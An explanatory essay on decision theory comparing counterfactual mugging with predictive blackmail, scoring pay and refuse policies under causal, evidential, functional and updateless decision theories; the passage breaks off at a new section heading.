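# Paying a Predictor and Refusing a Blackmailer: Who Made the Losing Branch in Counterfactual Mugging

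## How to score a policy when someone predicts it

Counterfactual mugging is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of which choice is best for an agent with given beliefs and preferences. In *Counterfactual Mugging*, Nesov (2009) imagined Omega, an honest predictor that tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, Omega pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have handed over the $100 on tails. The agent first hears of the setup after the coin has landed tails.

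A related thought experiment replaces Omega with a blackmailer who can also predict people. He works out who would pay to avert some harm and threatens only those people. As in counterfactual mugging, the victim gets the bad news before the request for money, and by then the victim would lose less by paying than by suffering the harm.

In both stories someone asks for money from an agent already in a losing position, but some decision theorists would pay Omega and refuse the blackmailer. Perhaps the difference is that the blackmailer created his victim's predicament, whereas a coin toss created the predicament of the agent Omega asks. Perhaps threats would become rarer if people refused them, while the coin would still land tails half the time whoever was playing. Or the difference may lie in motive, since the blackmailer wants the money and Omega seems not to care about it. To judge between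 these explanations, we need a way to score a policy with a number. A policy is a rule, fixed in advance, for what the agent does after each observation it might make. A payer is an agent whose policy is to pay when asked, and a refuser is one whose policy is to refuse.

### Four ways of choosing

Decision theorists usually compare their theories on Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box holding either $1,000,000 or nothing, and can take the opaque box alone or both boxes. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already put the million in the opaque box if and only if she expected the agent to take that box alone.

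Under causal decision theory (CDT), the agent chooses the act whose causal effects are best, given what it now knows. The predictor has already made its prediction, so nothing the agent does can alter the contents of the opaque box. Taking both boxes pays $1,000 more whatever the chance that the opaque box is full, so the CDT agent takes both. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, write the quantity this agent maximises as E[U | do(D = d), Obs], where U is the payoff, D the decision and Obs whatever the agent has observed. The "do" marks an intervention, which sets the act directly and can change its effects but not its causes.

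Evidential decision theory (EDT) replaces the intervention with ordinary conditioning, E[U | D = d, Obs], so the agent chooses the act that would be the best news. Taking only the one box is strong evidence that it is full, so the EDT agent compares $990,000 with $11,000 and takes one box. But an act can be evidence of something it does not influence. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) illustrate this in *Functional Decision Theory* with a lesion that makes people fond of smoking and also gives them cancer, in an imaginary world where smoking itself is harmless. A simple EDT agent gives up smoking to avoid the bad news, although giving up offers no protection. More elaborate versions of EDT escape this result, but they also take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

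Yudkowsky and Soares propose functional decision theory (FDT), in which an agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure wherever anyone runs or predicts that procedure. They compare this to two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe, which must show the same answer to the same sum even though neither affects the other. A good prediction of the agent is tied to the agent's choice in this way and a lesion is not, so an FDT agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem and smokes in the smoking lesion problem. No one has a method for learning which facts depend on the output of a decision procedure, as statisticians have for learning from experiments what causes what. Yudkowsky and Soares describe this as perhaps the largest open problem for FDT.

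Updateless choice means choosing the policy that is best by the probabilities held before any observation, and then following it. Its effect is clearest in a version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes, where the predictor puts a million dollars in the second box only if she expects the agent to take that box alone on seeing it full. A CDT or EDT agent who sees the million takes both boxes, because taking only one can no longer cause the money to be there or provide evidence that it is. An updateless agent takes only the second box, because agents who follow that policy nearly always find it full. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai (2009) proposed a procedure of this kind, in which the agent does not explicitly update on what it has seen and sums expected utility across the possible worlds.

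Updatelessness is the feature that matters most for an agent who has already seen the coin land tails. MacDermott and colleagues show that it requires the agent both to evaluate whole rules instead of single acts and to stop conditioning on its observation. Either CDT or EDT can be made updateless. They classify FDT as already updateless, and Yudkowsky and Soares note that their own preferred version of FDT ranges over policies. MacDermott and colleagues also argue that updatelessness, not the calculator-like notion of dependence, explains why an FDT agent takes only one transparent box, as an updateless CDT agent also does.

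### The value of a policy

A branch is one of the ways a situation can unfold, with its own probability and payoff. The losing branch is the one in which someone asks the agent to pay or in which the agent faces harm. To find the value of a policy, one multiplies each branch's probability, given the policy, by the payoff the policy earns in that branch, and adds up the results:

V(policy) = Σ P(branch | policy) × U(branch, policy)

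With transparent boxes, the branches are "full" and "empty". An agent who takes only the second box when it is full, and takes the $1,000 when it is empty, can expect 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010. An agent who always takes both can expect 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. The policy matters even when the predictor is much less accurate. In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) work through the opaque-box problem with a predictor who is right only 75% of the time, and one-boxing still has the higher expected payoff, $750,000 against $251,000.

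*Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (McAllister 2011) gives a more general version of the formula, as a sum over complete histories of the world. A complete history already includes whether the agent paid, so its utility is the same under every policy, and the policy affects only the probabilities. Branches are coarser: "tails" covers a world in which the agent pays and another in which it refuses, so the policy appears in U as well as in P. Whether a policy changes a payoff or a probability therefore depends partly on how we draw the branches. Here we draw them at the event that puts the agent in its predicament or spares it, such as a coin toss or the arrival of a threat, and count everything else as payoff.

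P(branch | policy) also needs a standpoint, since probabilities belong to someone at some time. The natural choice is a moment before the prediction. Cooper and colleagues warn that the choice can matter. If a predictor works from the agent's DNA at birth, then according to CDT no policy adopted later in life influences the prediction. The agent may also never have occupied the chosen standpoint. Nesov's agent, for example, knew nothing of the game until the coin had landed. Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, in *Embedded Agency* (2019), accordingly describe updateless decision theory as an elegant solution that makes sense only if the earlier self can foresee every possible situation. The thought experiments avoid this problem by stipulating the odds. Correlations like the one between smoking and the lesion do not count, because a branch's probability varies with the policy only where the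 policy influences the branch or someone acts on a prediction of the policy.

A policy's high score does not settle whether an agent should stick to it after getting the bad news. Wolfgang Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, grants that people who take one transparent box usually leave with a million. He still calls their choice irrational, because an agent looking at two full boxes is certain to gain $1,000 by taking both. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that if it is rational to bind oneself to a policy, it is rational to behave as though one had. They and Schwarz disagree about rationality, not arithmetic. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, point out that even a CDT agent would pay for the chance to bind itself if the prediction still lay ahead. They also argue for comparing policies on the grounds that "Do whatever is best given what I have observed"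 is itself a policy, so an agent who compares policies can always imitate one who updates, but not the reverse.

### Payoffs and probabilities

The policy appears twice in the formula, so it can change the payoffs inside the branches or how likely the branches are.

To see the effect on payoffs, suppose that a boiler fails in half of all winters, whoever the tenant is. When it fails, the landlord asks the tenant to pay $40 towards the repair but cannot enforce this. When the boiler keeps working, he takes $100 off the rent if he predicts that the tenant would have paid had it failed. His predictions are always right.

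- Contribute: 0.5 × (−$40) + 0.5 × $100 = $30
- Refuse: 0.5 × $0 + 0.5 × $0 = $0

The boiler failure is exogenous, meaning that its probability is the same whatever the agent's policy is. But the policy changes the payoff in each branch, including the branch where the landlord asks for nothing.

To see how a policy affects probabilities, suppose a door-to-door salesman is good at predicting who will buy. He visits 90% of the households that would buy from him and 10% of those that would refuse. Once he is at the door, the householder can buy for $30 or refuse and face an afternoon of argument, which they would pay $50 to avoid.

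- Buy: 0.9 × (−$30) + 0.1 × $0 = −$27
- Refuse: 0.1 × (−$50) + 0.9 × $0 = −$5

Once the salesman is at the door, buying costs $20 less than refusing, but a policy of buying costs $22 more on average because it brings him round much more often. Switching from buying to refusing cuts the chance of a visit by 0.8, which saves $24 at $30 a visit. The remaining 0.1 chance of a visit costs $2 more, because each visit is $20 worse for a refuser. This advantage depends on how well the salesman can tell households apart. Refusing is better only if refusers get fewer than 60% as many visits as buyers, because a visit costs a buyer $30 and a refuser $50.

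The two examples also differ in how the agent fares relative to its outside option, which is what it has if the other party never involves it. The outside option is $0 in both examples. The tenant who contributes ends up $30 better off than if the landlord had never made the arrangement. The household can only lose from the salesman's existence, and its best policy limits the expected loss to $5. The best available policy can therefore leave an agent worse off than if the other party had stayed away. Seeing this requires comparing payers and refusers with the outside option as well as with each other.

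Researchers in reinforcement learning, which trains programs by reward, have arrived at the same division. According to *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026), Bell and colleagues formalised environments in which the rewards, or the transitions from one state to the next, depend directly on the learner's policy. Programs that learn the value of individual actions can do badly there because they can settle only on a policy that still looks best to an agent who expects to follow it, which may not be the optimal one.

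### What "engineered" can mean

"Engineered" can mean at least three things when we say that the blackmailer engineered his victim's losing branch and that nobody engineered the coin's: that another party built the branch, that the branch's probability depends on how that party predicts the agent will respond, or that the party built the branch to extract money. All three are true of a blackmail case that Soares and Fallenstein describe, in which a researcher writes a destructive computer virus, releases it only when confident that the victim will pay, and does so for the payment.

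There are everyday examples where only some of them hold. A court that summons jurors by lot creates a branch in which people lose a day's work, but it is equally likely to pick willing and unwilling people, and it isn't after their money. A fraudster who posts the same false invoice to every address in a town is after money, but payers and refusers are equally likely to receive one. A psychologist might give a tedious task only to volunteers she expects to finish it. The probability of getting the task then depends on a predicted response, but she isn't after the volunteers' money.

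It can even be unclear who made the losing branch. Omega's coin lands tails by chance alone, but Omega decided to ask for $100 when it does.

Unless qualified, "engineered" means that another party brings the branch about because of how it expects the agent to respond. This definition covers both origin and prediction but leaves motive open. The eight cases below separate origin, prediction and motive to find out which of them makes the difference between paying and refusing.

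## A fair coin: the original counterfactual mugging

In *Counterfactual Mugging*, Omega flips a fair coin and asks the agent for $100 if it lands tails. If it lands heads, Omega gives the agent $10,000 if the agent would have paid on tails. Omega can work out what an agent would do if asked, even when it never asks.

Nesov ruled out the easy reasons for paying. Omega will never return, so a reputation for paying would not help the agent, and nothing else in the world depends on its answer. The coin is deterministic, so even on the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, where different outcomes of a chance event occur in different worlds, almost no world contains a version of the agent who saw heads and collected. The agent also first hears of the game after the toss, so it could not have signed a contract beforehand to forfeit $1,000 to a third party if it refused to pay.

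The idea is slightly older than Nesov's post. A commenter there pointed out that the philosopher Kenny Easwaran had described a similar case in 2007, which came from Josh von Korff, a physics student at Berkeley. In von Korff's case, a traveller in ancient Greece meets either a beggar or a god each day.

### What paying is worth

Nesov scored the two policies from a moment before the toss:

- Pay: 0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950
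- Refuse: 0.5 × $0 + 0.5 × $0 = $0

The coin lands tails half the time whether or not the agent would pay, so refusing doesn't make Omega's request less likely. A policy of paying or refusing changes only the payoffs. A payer loses $100 on tails and gains $10,000 on heads. Without Omega, the agent would get $0, so Omega's existence leaves a payer $4,950 better off on average, but $100 worse off if the coin lands tails.

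This holds even if Omega is not a very good predictor. Suppose Omega is right with probability a for both payers and refusers. A payer's expected gain is then 0.5 × a × $10,000 − $50, and a refuser's is 0.5 × (1 − a) × $10,000, which comes from Omega's mistakes. The payer's expected gain is larger when a is above 50.5%. Omega's motive does not affect this calculation unless it leads Omega to rig the coin.

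### Who pays and who refuses

A CDT agent who has seen tails compares E[U | do(pay), tails] = −$100 with E[U | do(refuse), tails] = $0. It refuses, because paying causes nothing good.

An EDT agent also refuses to pay, although it takes only one box in Newcomb's problem, where it does not yet know what the opaque box holds. In counterfactual mugging, paying is still evidence that Omega would have given the agent $10,000 on heads. But the agent already knows that the coin landed tails, so this evidence does not raise the amount it expects to receive.

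An updateless agent still gives heads and tails a weight of one half each after learning the result. It compares an expected $4,950 from paying with $0 from refusing, so it pays. *Another attempt to explain UDT*, a 2010 blog post on updateless decision theory, explains that the decision affects a heads universe and a tails universe of equal weight, and that learning which one the agent is in makes no difference to a theory that does not update. An FDT agent that chooses between policies pays for the same reason, as does an updateless CDT agent if it evaluates the policy from a point before Omega's prediction.

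CDT agents therefore disagree with their earlier selves. Before the toss, a CDT agent that knew about the game would want to be the kind of agent that pays on tails, but after the coin lands tails it refuses.

A similar conflict can arise when nobody offers a prize. *Embedded Agency* describes a game in which Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and may show it to Bob. Bob, who knows how she plays, then states a probability p that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. If her card is low, showing it costs her nothing, while hiding it leaves Bob unsure and costs her 25 cents. But if she always shows low cards, Bob will know that a hidden card is high, and she will lose a full dollar each time she draws one. She then loses 50 cents a game on average, compared with 25 if she always hides her card. Demski and Garrabrant treat this game as equivalent to counterfactual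 mugging. Alice with a low card is like the agent who has seen tails, because the 25 cents she gives up would have helped her only if she had drawn a high card.

### The coin has already landed

Nesov granted that paying seems absurd from where the agent stands, and ended by asking whether giving up $100 for a purely counterfactual benefit is an example of winning. "Winning" alludes to a slogan from arguments about Newcomb's problem, that rational agents should win. People who take one box say there is no point in reasoning impeccably if it leaves you with $1,000 when others get a million. In counterfactual mugging the slogan seems to support refusing, since an agent that refuses keeps its $100.

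Someone who objects to paying can accept every number in Nesov's calculation, including the $10,000 a refuser would have missed out on had the coin landed heads. They say this is irrelevant because the coin landed tails, so repeating the calculation doesn't answer them. It also doesn't help to say that the agent would have committed to paying if it had known about the game, because it didn't know and made no commitment. Acting as if it had committed to taking one box in Newcomb's problem usually gets an agent a million dollars, but acting as if it had committed to paying Omega only loses it $100.

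One commenter on Nesov's post offered a more familiar case. A company is selling the last two tickets in a lottery with a $10,000 prize, and one of them must win. You are out, so your neighbour Bob buys one for you with $100 of his own money. It loses, and he asks you to pay him back. Many people would feel that they owed Bob the money, although they too would be paying for a chance they had already lost. But you have to go on living next to Bob, and you may want similar favours from him. Bob's offer also didn't depend on a prediction that you would repay him. The case makes paying for a lost chance look less strange, but it doesn't show that you owe anything to a stranger who will never return.

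Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, gives a more general reason for doubting that the lack of an earlier commitment matters. Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne had argued that if a decision theory gives bad results only for agents who cannot bind themselves to a plan, the theory is not at fault. That would excuse CDT and EDT here, since agents following either theory would have bound themselves to pay had they been able to. Meacham replies that an agent who can bind itself has extra options and so faces a different problem. Doing well in that problem does not excuse doing badly in the original one, particularly when other theories do well without any binding. He gives as an example "cohesive decision theory", which tells agents to do what they would have bound themselves to do. It scores a strategy by

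CoEU(strategy) = Σ ic(w : strategy) × iu(w)

where w ranges over possible worlds, ic stands for the agent's initial credences, and iu for its initial utilities. The agent needs no willpower or foresight, and need not have promised anything. Applied to counterfactual mugging, the theory tells the agent to pay as long as its initial credence in heads was one half. It makes no difference that the coin was deterministic, because the credence reflects what the agent did not know. An agent built after the toss, with the result among its initial beliefs, would have no such reason to pay.

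Meacham's argument works best against someone who is embarrassed by CDT's result and blames it on the agent's inability to bind itself. It has less force against a defender of CDT who thinks refusing is plainly correct, because that defender doesn't need an excuse for the result.

*Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* proposes a compromise. Everyone agrees that people should bind themselves in advance when doing so benefits them. The post therefore recommends making a single general commitment, as soon as possible, to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to. A person can keep this commitment out of loyalty to their past self, without believing that each act it requires is rational in itself. The post also argues that judging an agent's dispositions instead of its separate acts is not enough. If the coin was deterministic, heads could never have happened,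 so a disposition to pay, judged by what the agent knows after the toss, only loses $100.

Anyone who has already made a general commitment has a good reason to pay Omega. Someone who meets Omega first and hears the argument for the commitment afterwards has less reason to pay. The argument gives them a reason to commit to paying in future muggings, but they can still ask why they should pay in this one.

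Some defenders of paying change the game so that the agent who pays also collects. Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, then gives the agent $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid on the other result. An agent who pays either way ends up with $9,900 for certain, and one who never pays gets nothing. An agent that ignores what it would have done on the other result can therefore miss out on money in the actual world. But an agent can pay in this game for selfish reasons. If it expects to act alike on heads and tails, paying now is good evidence that it would have paid on the other result, and so that it will receive $10,000. Nesov's game doesn't offer this reason to pay, because nobody receives any money from Omega after tails.

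There could be a selfish reason to pay, or something close to one, if Omega makes its predictions by running a copy of the agent and telling the copy that the coin landed tails. An agent who hears "tails" could then be the copy, and if it is, agreeing to pay earns the original $10,000. A CDT agent who cares about the original should pay if it thinks there is more than a 1 in 101 chance that it is the copy. This argument depends on how Omega makes its predictions, and Nesov says only that Omega can compute what the agent would do. Omega might only need to know which decision theory the agent follows.

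It is still disputed whether an agent should give weight to a possibility it knows did not come about. An agent could consistently care only about outcomes that are still possible given what it knows, although before the toss it would have preferred not to be that kind of agent. Paying is harder to accept when the stakes are higher. Suppose that paying after tails means losing a hand, and that the reward after heads would have been having one's life saved. The policy of paying may still look excellent before the toss, but plenty of people who would give up $100 would keep the hand. They may lack the nerve to follow the policy, or they may have been willing to pay the $100 mainly because it was a small sum.

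### A predictor who rewards refusers

Even someone who accepts updateless choice may doubt that it favours paying. In the comments on *Counterfactual Mugging*, a reader called Caspian introduced No-mega, another trustworthy predictor. No-mega asks for nothing and gives $10,000 to anyone it predicts would have refused if Omega had asked them for $100.

Caspian then imagined a magic box. With probability p, No-mega comes out of it. Otherwise Omega comes out and tosses its coin. Before the box opens, the two policies are worth:

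- Pay Omega if asked: (1 − p) × $4,950
- Refuse: p × $10,000

Paying is better only if p is below 4,950/14,950, or about 33.1%. If the two predictors are equally likely, a payer can expect $2,475 and a refuser $5,000. An updateless agent who began with those odds would refuse to pay Omega, even after Omega had stepped out of the box.

Yudkowsky replied that he would collect from No-mega only if it asked what he would do knowing about No-mega. His policy could be to pay Omega unless he had reason to suspect that No-mega existed. Nesov similarly answered that the agent should commit to paying in exactly the situation he had described, not to paying anyone who asks. Both replies deal with an agent with no particular reason to expect No-mega. An agent facing Caspian's box does have a reason, and for that agent the answer depends on p.

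Others complain that No-mega proves too much. One could just as easily imagine a predictor who rewards people for taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, and if every such possibility counted, no thought experiment of this kind would have an answer. One way out is to notice that for every No-mega there could be a mirror image who gives $10,000 to people who would have paid Omega. Let w, n and m be the prior probabilities of Omega, No-mega and the mirror image, with only one of them ever turning up. Paying is then the better policy when

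4,950w + 10,000m > 10,000n

If the agent has no more reason to expect No-mega than its mirror image, the two cancel out and the agent pays.

Suppose, though, that the agent started out thinking Omega and No-mega equally likely, did not consider mirror images, and has now met Omega. An updateless agent still considers heads after seeing tails, so critics ask why it should ignore No-mega after meeting Omega. The agent keeps the $100 if it treats the two observations alike. If it updates on both, it knows that it is facing Omega and that the coin landed tails, and if it updates on neither, refusing is worth $5,000 and paying $2,475.

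One defence is that an updateless agent can respond to what it sees without changing any probabilities. Suppose it has a 75% chance of finding a sign that offers $5 for pressing a red button, and a 25% chance of finding one that offers $5 for pressing a green button. If it sees the green sign, it presses green, because its response to that sign has no effect in worlds where the sign says red. Similarly, its response to Omega may matter mainly in worlds that contain Omega. But No-mega pays out according to what the agent would do on meeting Omega, so that response affects the agent's payoff in No-mega's world too.

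A better defence is that No-mega has a lower prior probability than Omega. Its description has to include a description of Omega's game, which makes it the more complicated hypothesis. If the prior halves a hypothesis's probability for each extra bit needed to describe it, a hundred extra bits would make No-mega 2¹⁰⁰ times less likely than Omega. The agent would then favour Omega before meeting either of them, and wouldn't have to update in order to pay. The argument depends on that choice of prior, and the hundred bits are a guess.

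People usually treat Omega's existence as part of the problem and ask the agent to set aside only the result of the toss. Any decision problem has to leave some possibilities out, but the idea of updateless choice gives no reason for treating the toss differently from Omega's appearance. A thoroughly updateless agent would set aside both and go back to its prior over predictors. It would pay if it had only a vague suspicion that someone might reward refusers, but it would keep the $100 if it had started out believing that No-mega was as likely as Omega, with no mirror image of No-mega to balance it.

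## A blackmailer who threatens only those who would pay

Omega does not control how the coin lands in counterfactual mugging, but a blackmailer chooses whether there will be a losing branch. In Soares and Fallenstein's Counterfactual Blackmail, he bases that choice on a prediction of his victim, an artificial agent that has grown rich on the stock market. The blackmailer is an AI researcher known for his honesty, who has obtained the agent's source code and can use it to predict the agent perfectly. He has written a virus that would crash the market and cost him and the agent at least $150 million each. After its release, the virus would lie dormant for a day, and only a $100 million payment from the agent would stop it from activating.

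The researcher dislikes risk and would suffer in the crash too, so he releases the virus only if he is quite sure that the agent will pay. An agent that would pay therefore loses $100 million, while one that would refuse loses nothing. Yet once the virus is released, an agent saves at least $50 million by paying.

Soares and Fallenstein point out that CDT's recommendations conflict in this case. A CDT agent designing another agent for this situation would build one that refuses, but a CDT agent already in it, with the virus released, pays.

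### After the letter arrives

Yudkowsky and Soares adapted the case as Mechanical Blackmail, with a much wider gap between the demand and the harm. A blackmailer has information that incriminates both herself and the agent. She has written a program that would publish it, costing each of them $1,000,000. Once the program is running, even she cannot stop it unless the agent wires her $1,000 within 24 hours. She is a perfect predictor, and she starts the program only if she expects the agent to pay. The program notifies the agent by letter, and the letter has now arrived.

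The mechanism matters because it removes any hope that she is bluffing or will relent. A CDT agent takes the running program as given and compares two acts:

- E[U | do(pay), letter] = −$1,000
- E[U | do(refuse), letter] = −$1,000,000

It pays, since nothing it does now can stop the program from having started.

An EDT agent gets the same two figures by conditioning on each act. It pays too, because it already knows the letter has come, just as it refuses to pay Omega once it knows the coin landed tails.

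An FDT agent considers what would happen if its decision procedure responded to a letter with "pay" or with "refuse". The blackmailer's prediction depends on that output. If the output is "pay", the agent will almost certainly receive a letter and lose $1,000. If the output is "refuse", a letter would cost the agent $1,000,000, but it will almost certainly not receive one. The agent therefore refuses, even after receiving a letter.

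Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the letter does affect the FDT agent's reasoning, even though the agent may seem to ignore it, because the agent is choosing what to do given a letter rather than what to do without one. The agent also believes that the letter is real, but it doesn't hold the letter's arrival fixed when it imagines deciding differently.

With a perfect predictor, it is odd to ask what a refuser should do with the letter, since no refuser ever receives one. The blackmailer stays away because the agent would refuse, so the agent never has to. The question becomes more pressing when the blackmailer can make mistakes, because some refusers then get letters, and each of them loses $1,000,000 by sticking to the policy.

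Soares and Fallenstein suggest that a refusing agent can be understood as acting as if it cannot tell whether it is really seeing the threat or is only part of the blackmailer's prediction. If the blackmailer predicts by running a copy of the agent, even a CDT agent may actually be unsure which it is, as it may in counterfactual mugging. In counterfactual mugging, a 1 in 101 chance of being the copy was enough to make paying worthwhile. In Mechanical Blackmail, a CDT agent that cares about the original and expects the original to pay will refuse only if it is more than 99.9% sure that it is the copy, because refusing as the copy would save the original $1,000, while refusing as the original would cost an extra $999,000. If it expects the original to refuse, though, a copy's refusal saves the original $1,000,000, and slightly less than even odds of being the copy are enough. At even odds,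 then, such an agent could consistently pay or consistently refuse, depending on which it expected of itself.

### How selective the blackmailer must be

Suppose a blackmailer threatens payers with probability p₁ and refusers with probability p₀. Let D be the demand and H the harm that follows a refusal. The two policies are worth:

- Pay: −p₁ × D
- Refuse: −p₀ × H

Refusing is the better policy when p₀ × H is less than p₁ × D, or

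p₀/p₁ < D/H

In Mechanical Blackmail, D/H is 0.001, so refusing is better only if refusers get less than a thousandth as many letters as the same number of payers would. In Counterfactual Blackmail, D/H is $100 million divided by $150 million, or about 0.67. The same rule applied to the door-to-door salesman, with a threshold of 0.6.

A small demand backed by an enormous harm is therefore the hardest kind of blackmail to refuse, because refusers can lose more on average than payers even if the blackmailer rarely makes mistakes. If she is right about payers and refusers equally often, refusing is better when her accuracy is above H/(H + D). This threshold is 60% in Counterfactual Blackmail and about 99.9% in Mechanical Blackmail. In counterfactual mugging, paying is the better policy if Omega's accuracy is above only 50.5%.

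Yudkowsky and Soares give two examples with an imperfect blackmailer. In both, she always threatens payers, so p₁ is 1 and a payer always loses $1,000. In the first, she mistakes a refuser for a payer with probability 0.0009. A refuser then loses 0.0009 × $1,000,000 = $900 on average, so refusing is better by $100. In the second, they put the chance of error at 0.011% and conclude that an FDT agent would pay. But 0.011% of $1,000,000 is only $110, so refusing is better by $890. They probably meant 0.11%, which costs a refuser $1,100 on average and makes paying better.

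These figures assume that the blackmailer demands only one payment and that a refusal always brings the full harm. If a payer can expect further demands, D is larger than the sum in the letter. If the program might fail, or if people might not care about the scandal, the expected harm is less than $1,000,000. Either change raises the threshold and makes refusing more attractive.

The blackmailer chooses her victims carefully because publication also costs her $1,000,000, so she needs a thousand payments to make up for one refusal. If half the people she might threaten are refusers, she breaks even when p₀/p₁ is 0.001, the same ratio at which her victims would be indifferent between paying and refusing. In that population, refusing is the better policy whenever her business is profitable.

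This doesn't hold if refusers are rare. Suppose only one person in a hundred would refuse, and the blackmailer threatens every payer and, by mistake, 5% of refusers. For every hundred people, she collects $99,000 and loses $50,000 on average, so she still profits. A payer loses $1,000, while a refuser loses $50,000 on average. A lone refuser therefore can't count on the blackmailer's self-interest for protection. If a blackmailer doesn't select her victims at all, the ratio is 1, and paying is the better policy whenever the demand is smaller than the harm.

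How she makes her predictions also matters. Suppose she has noticed that dentists usually pay, and threatens dentists without finding out anything else about them. A dentist who would refuse is as likely to get a letter as any other dentist, so p₀ and p₁ are equal for an individual dentist. Refusers as a group may receive fewer letters, because fewer of them are dentists, but that is a correlation like the one between smoking and the lesion.

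*When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) raises the same difficulty for Newcomb's problem, with a predictor who sorts people into categories instead of modelling how each of them decides. It suggests that FDT might still recommend taking one box. The predictor learned about each category from earlier participants, who also had decision procedures, so an agent who imagines its own procedure giving a different output might imagine them acting differently too. Similarly, if most dentists reasoned alike and one would refuse to pay, earlier dentists might have refused too, and the blackmailer would have learned to avoid the profession. But this doesn't protect people who reach their decisions in different ways. FDT applies most clearly when the predictor simulates the agent's own thinking.

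### Raising a payoff and raising a probability

In *Unpacking the Concept of "Blackmail"* (2010), Nesov, who invented counterfactual mugging, described blackmail as a situation in which the blackmailer's decision leaves the victim with two options, both worse than the default, one of which benefits the blackmailer. The default is what would happen if the blackmailer did not make the threat, so it serves as the outside option. In ordinary bargaining, the default is worse for the agent than what the other party offers.

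Nesov objected to this definition because, by the time a threat or an offer arrives, the agent knows that the default did not happen, so it is unclear why the default should affect the decision. He suspected that "blackmail" might name people's feeling that they shouldn't cooperate, rather than a property of the situation that could explain why they shouldn't.

In the discussion below the post he tried a different approach, comparing blackmail with counterfactual mugging. In both, the agent accepts a loss in the branch it is actually in for the sake of another branch. In counterfactual mugging the loss improves the payoff in the other branch. In blackmail it makes the other branch more likely. The comparison is easy to see with the original coin and a perfect blackmailer:

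| | Pay Omega | Refuse Omega | Pay the blackmailer | Refuse the blackmailer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that someone asks for money | 50% | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| Payoff if someone asks | −$100 | $0 | −$1,000 | −$1,000,000 |
| Payoff if nobody asks | $10,000 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Value of the policy | $4,950 | $0 | −$1,000 | $0 |

Paying Omega changes only the payoffs. Refusing the blackmailer leaves the payoff at $0 when nobody asks for money, but raises the probability that nobody asks from 0 to 1.

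The table also shows why someone can pay Omega and refuse the blackmailer on the same principle. In each case, the better policy does worse if someone asks for money. The payer in counterfactual mugging gives up $100 that they could have kept, and a refuser who received the blackmailer's letter would give up $999,000. Accepting that loss makes each policy more valuable overall.

A payer gains on average from Omega's existence, but someone who refuses blackmail can at best be no worse off than if the blackmailer had never existed. Another commenter noted that you want someone making threats to choose another victim, but you want someone offering a good trade to choose you. Being known for giving in encourages people to dig up your secrets, while being known for buying encourages them to stock things you might want.

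An objector in the thread replied that the blackmailer, like the victim in Nesov's description, accepts a loss in one branch to make another more probable. A blackmailer might threaten to set off nuclear bombs that would kill both parties. Carrying out the threat if the victim refuses would be terrible for him, but committing to do so makes the victim more likely to give in.

Nesov answered that the blackmailer, unlike the victim, can decide not to make any threat, whether or not the victim would have given in. The blackmailer's choices can therefore change the payoffs in other branches as well as their probabilities, while the victim's choices, on Nesov's revised account, can change only the probabilities. Nesov called this a guess. When the objector asked for a simple model, Nesov replied that ordinary blackmail was already one.

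The answer works if the blackmailer's policy includes the decision to make the threat. It works less well if we look only at what he should do after a refusal, when he has already made the threat. He and his victim are then in similar positions, each deciding whether to accept a disaster because being willing to accept it should have prevented it. A country that promises to retaliate against a nuclear attack is in that position too. Nesov's comparison shows how a policy produces its value, but we can't use it to determine which party is the aggressor.

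### Code copied before the agent could commit

A CDT agent that expects blackmail can protect itself by committing to refuse, as long as the blackmailer has not yet made a prediction. Soares and Fallenstein designed Retro Blackmail to show the limits of this protection. The virus, the harm and the demand are the same as in Counterfactual Blackmail, but the researcher has a copy of the agent's original source code. After he obtains it, and before he decides whether to release the virus, the agent gets a chance to rewrite itself to refuse. The researcher knows this and takes it into account.

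It seems obvious that the agent should rewrite itself. The researcher could then work out from the original code that the agent would make itself refuse, and he would leave it alone.

A CDT agent, by contrast, reasons that the researcher is studying its old code, so nothing it does now can affect his prediction. If he predicts a rewrite, he won't release the virus, and the agent is safe whatever it does. If he predicts no rewrite, he will release the virus, and an agent that has rewritten itself will lose $150 million instead of $100 million. Rewriting itself can cost the agent $50 million and can't save it anything. The agent leaves its code alone, and the researcher, foreseeing this, releases the virus. Soares and Fallenstein add that if the agent is certain the researcher will predict no rewrite, it would pay $49 million to avoid rewriting itself.

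An agent that believes the researcher's prediction depends on its own reasoning reaches the opposite conclusion. It expects the version of itself that the researcher is studying to face the same choice and make the same decision. If the agent rewrites itself, that version will too, and the researcher will have no reason to release the virus.

Retro Blackmail is a counterexample to the suggestion that CDT's failures don't matter in an agent that can modify itself. A CDT agent would modify itself to do well in problems that start later, because the change can still influence what others predict. But it has no reason to prepare for predictions based on a copy of its code made before the change. Anyone who holds such a copy can exploit the agent, however carefully it has rewritten itself since.

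Comparing whole policies does not fix this either if the agent counts only their causal effects. Soares and Fallenstein note that a version of CDT that chooses between policies refuses in Counterfactual Blackmail but still pays in Retro Blackmail. In Retro Blackmail, as with the predictor who works from DNA taken at birth, the policy does not cause the prediction, although an accurate prediction will match it.

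In the formula for a policy's value, P(threat | policy) depends on how accurate the prediction is, not on when the researcher copied the code. A payer still loses $100 million, while a refuser loses nothing. Copying the code earlier therefore doesn't change which policy is worth more, but it does change which decision theories lead an agent to refuse.

### Someone who already holds the letter

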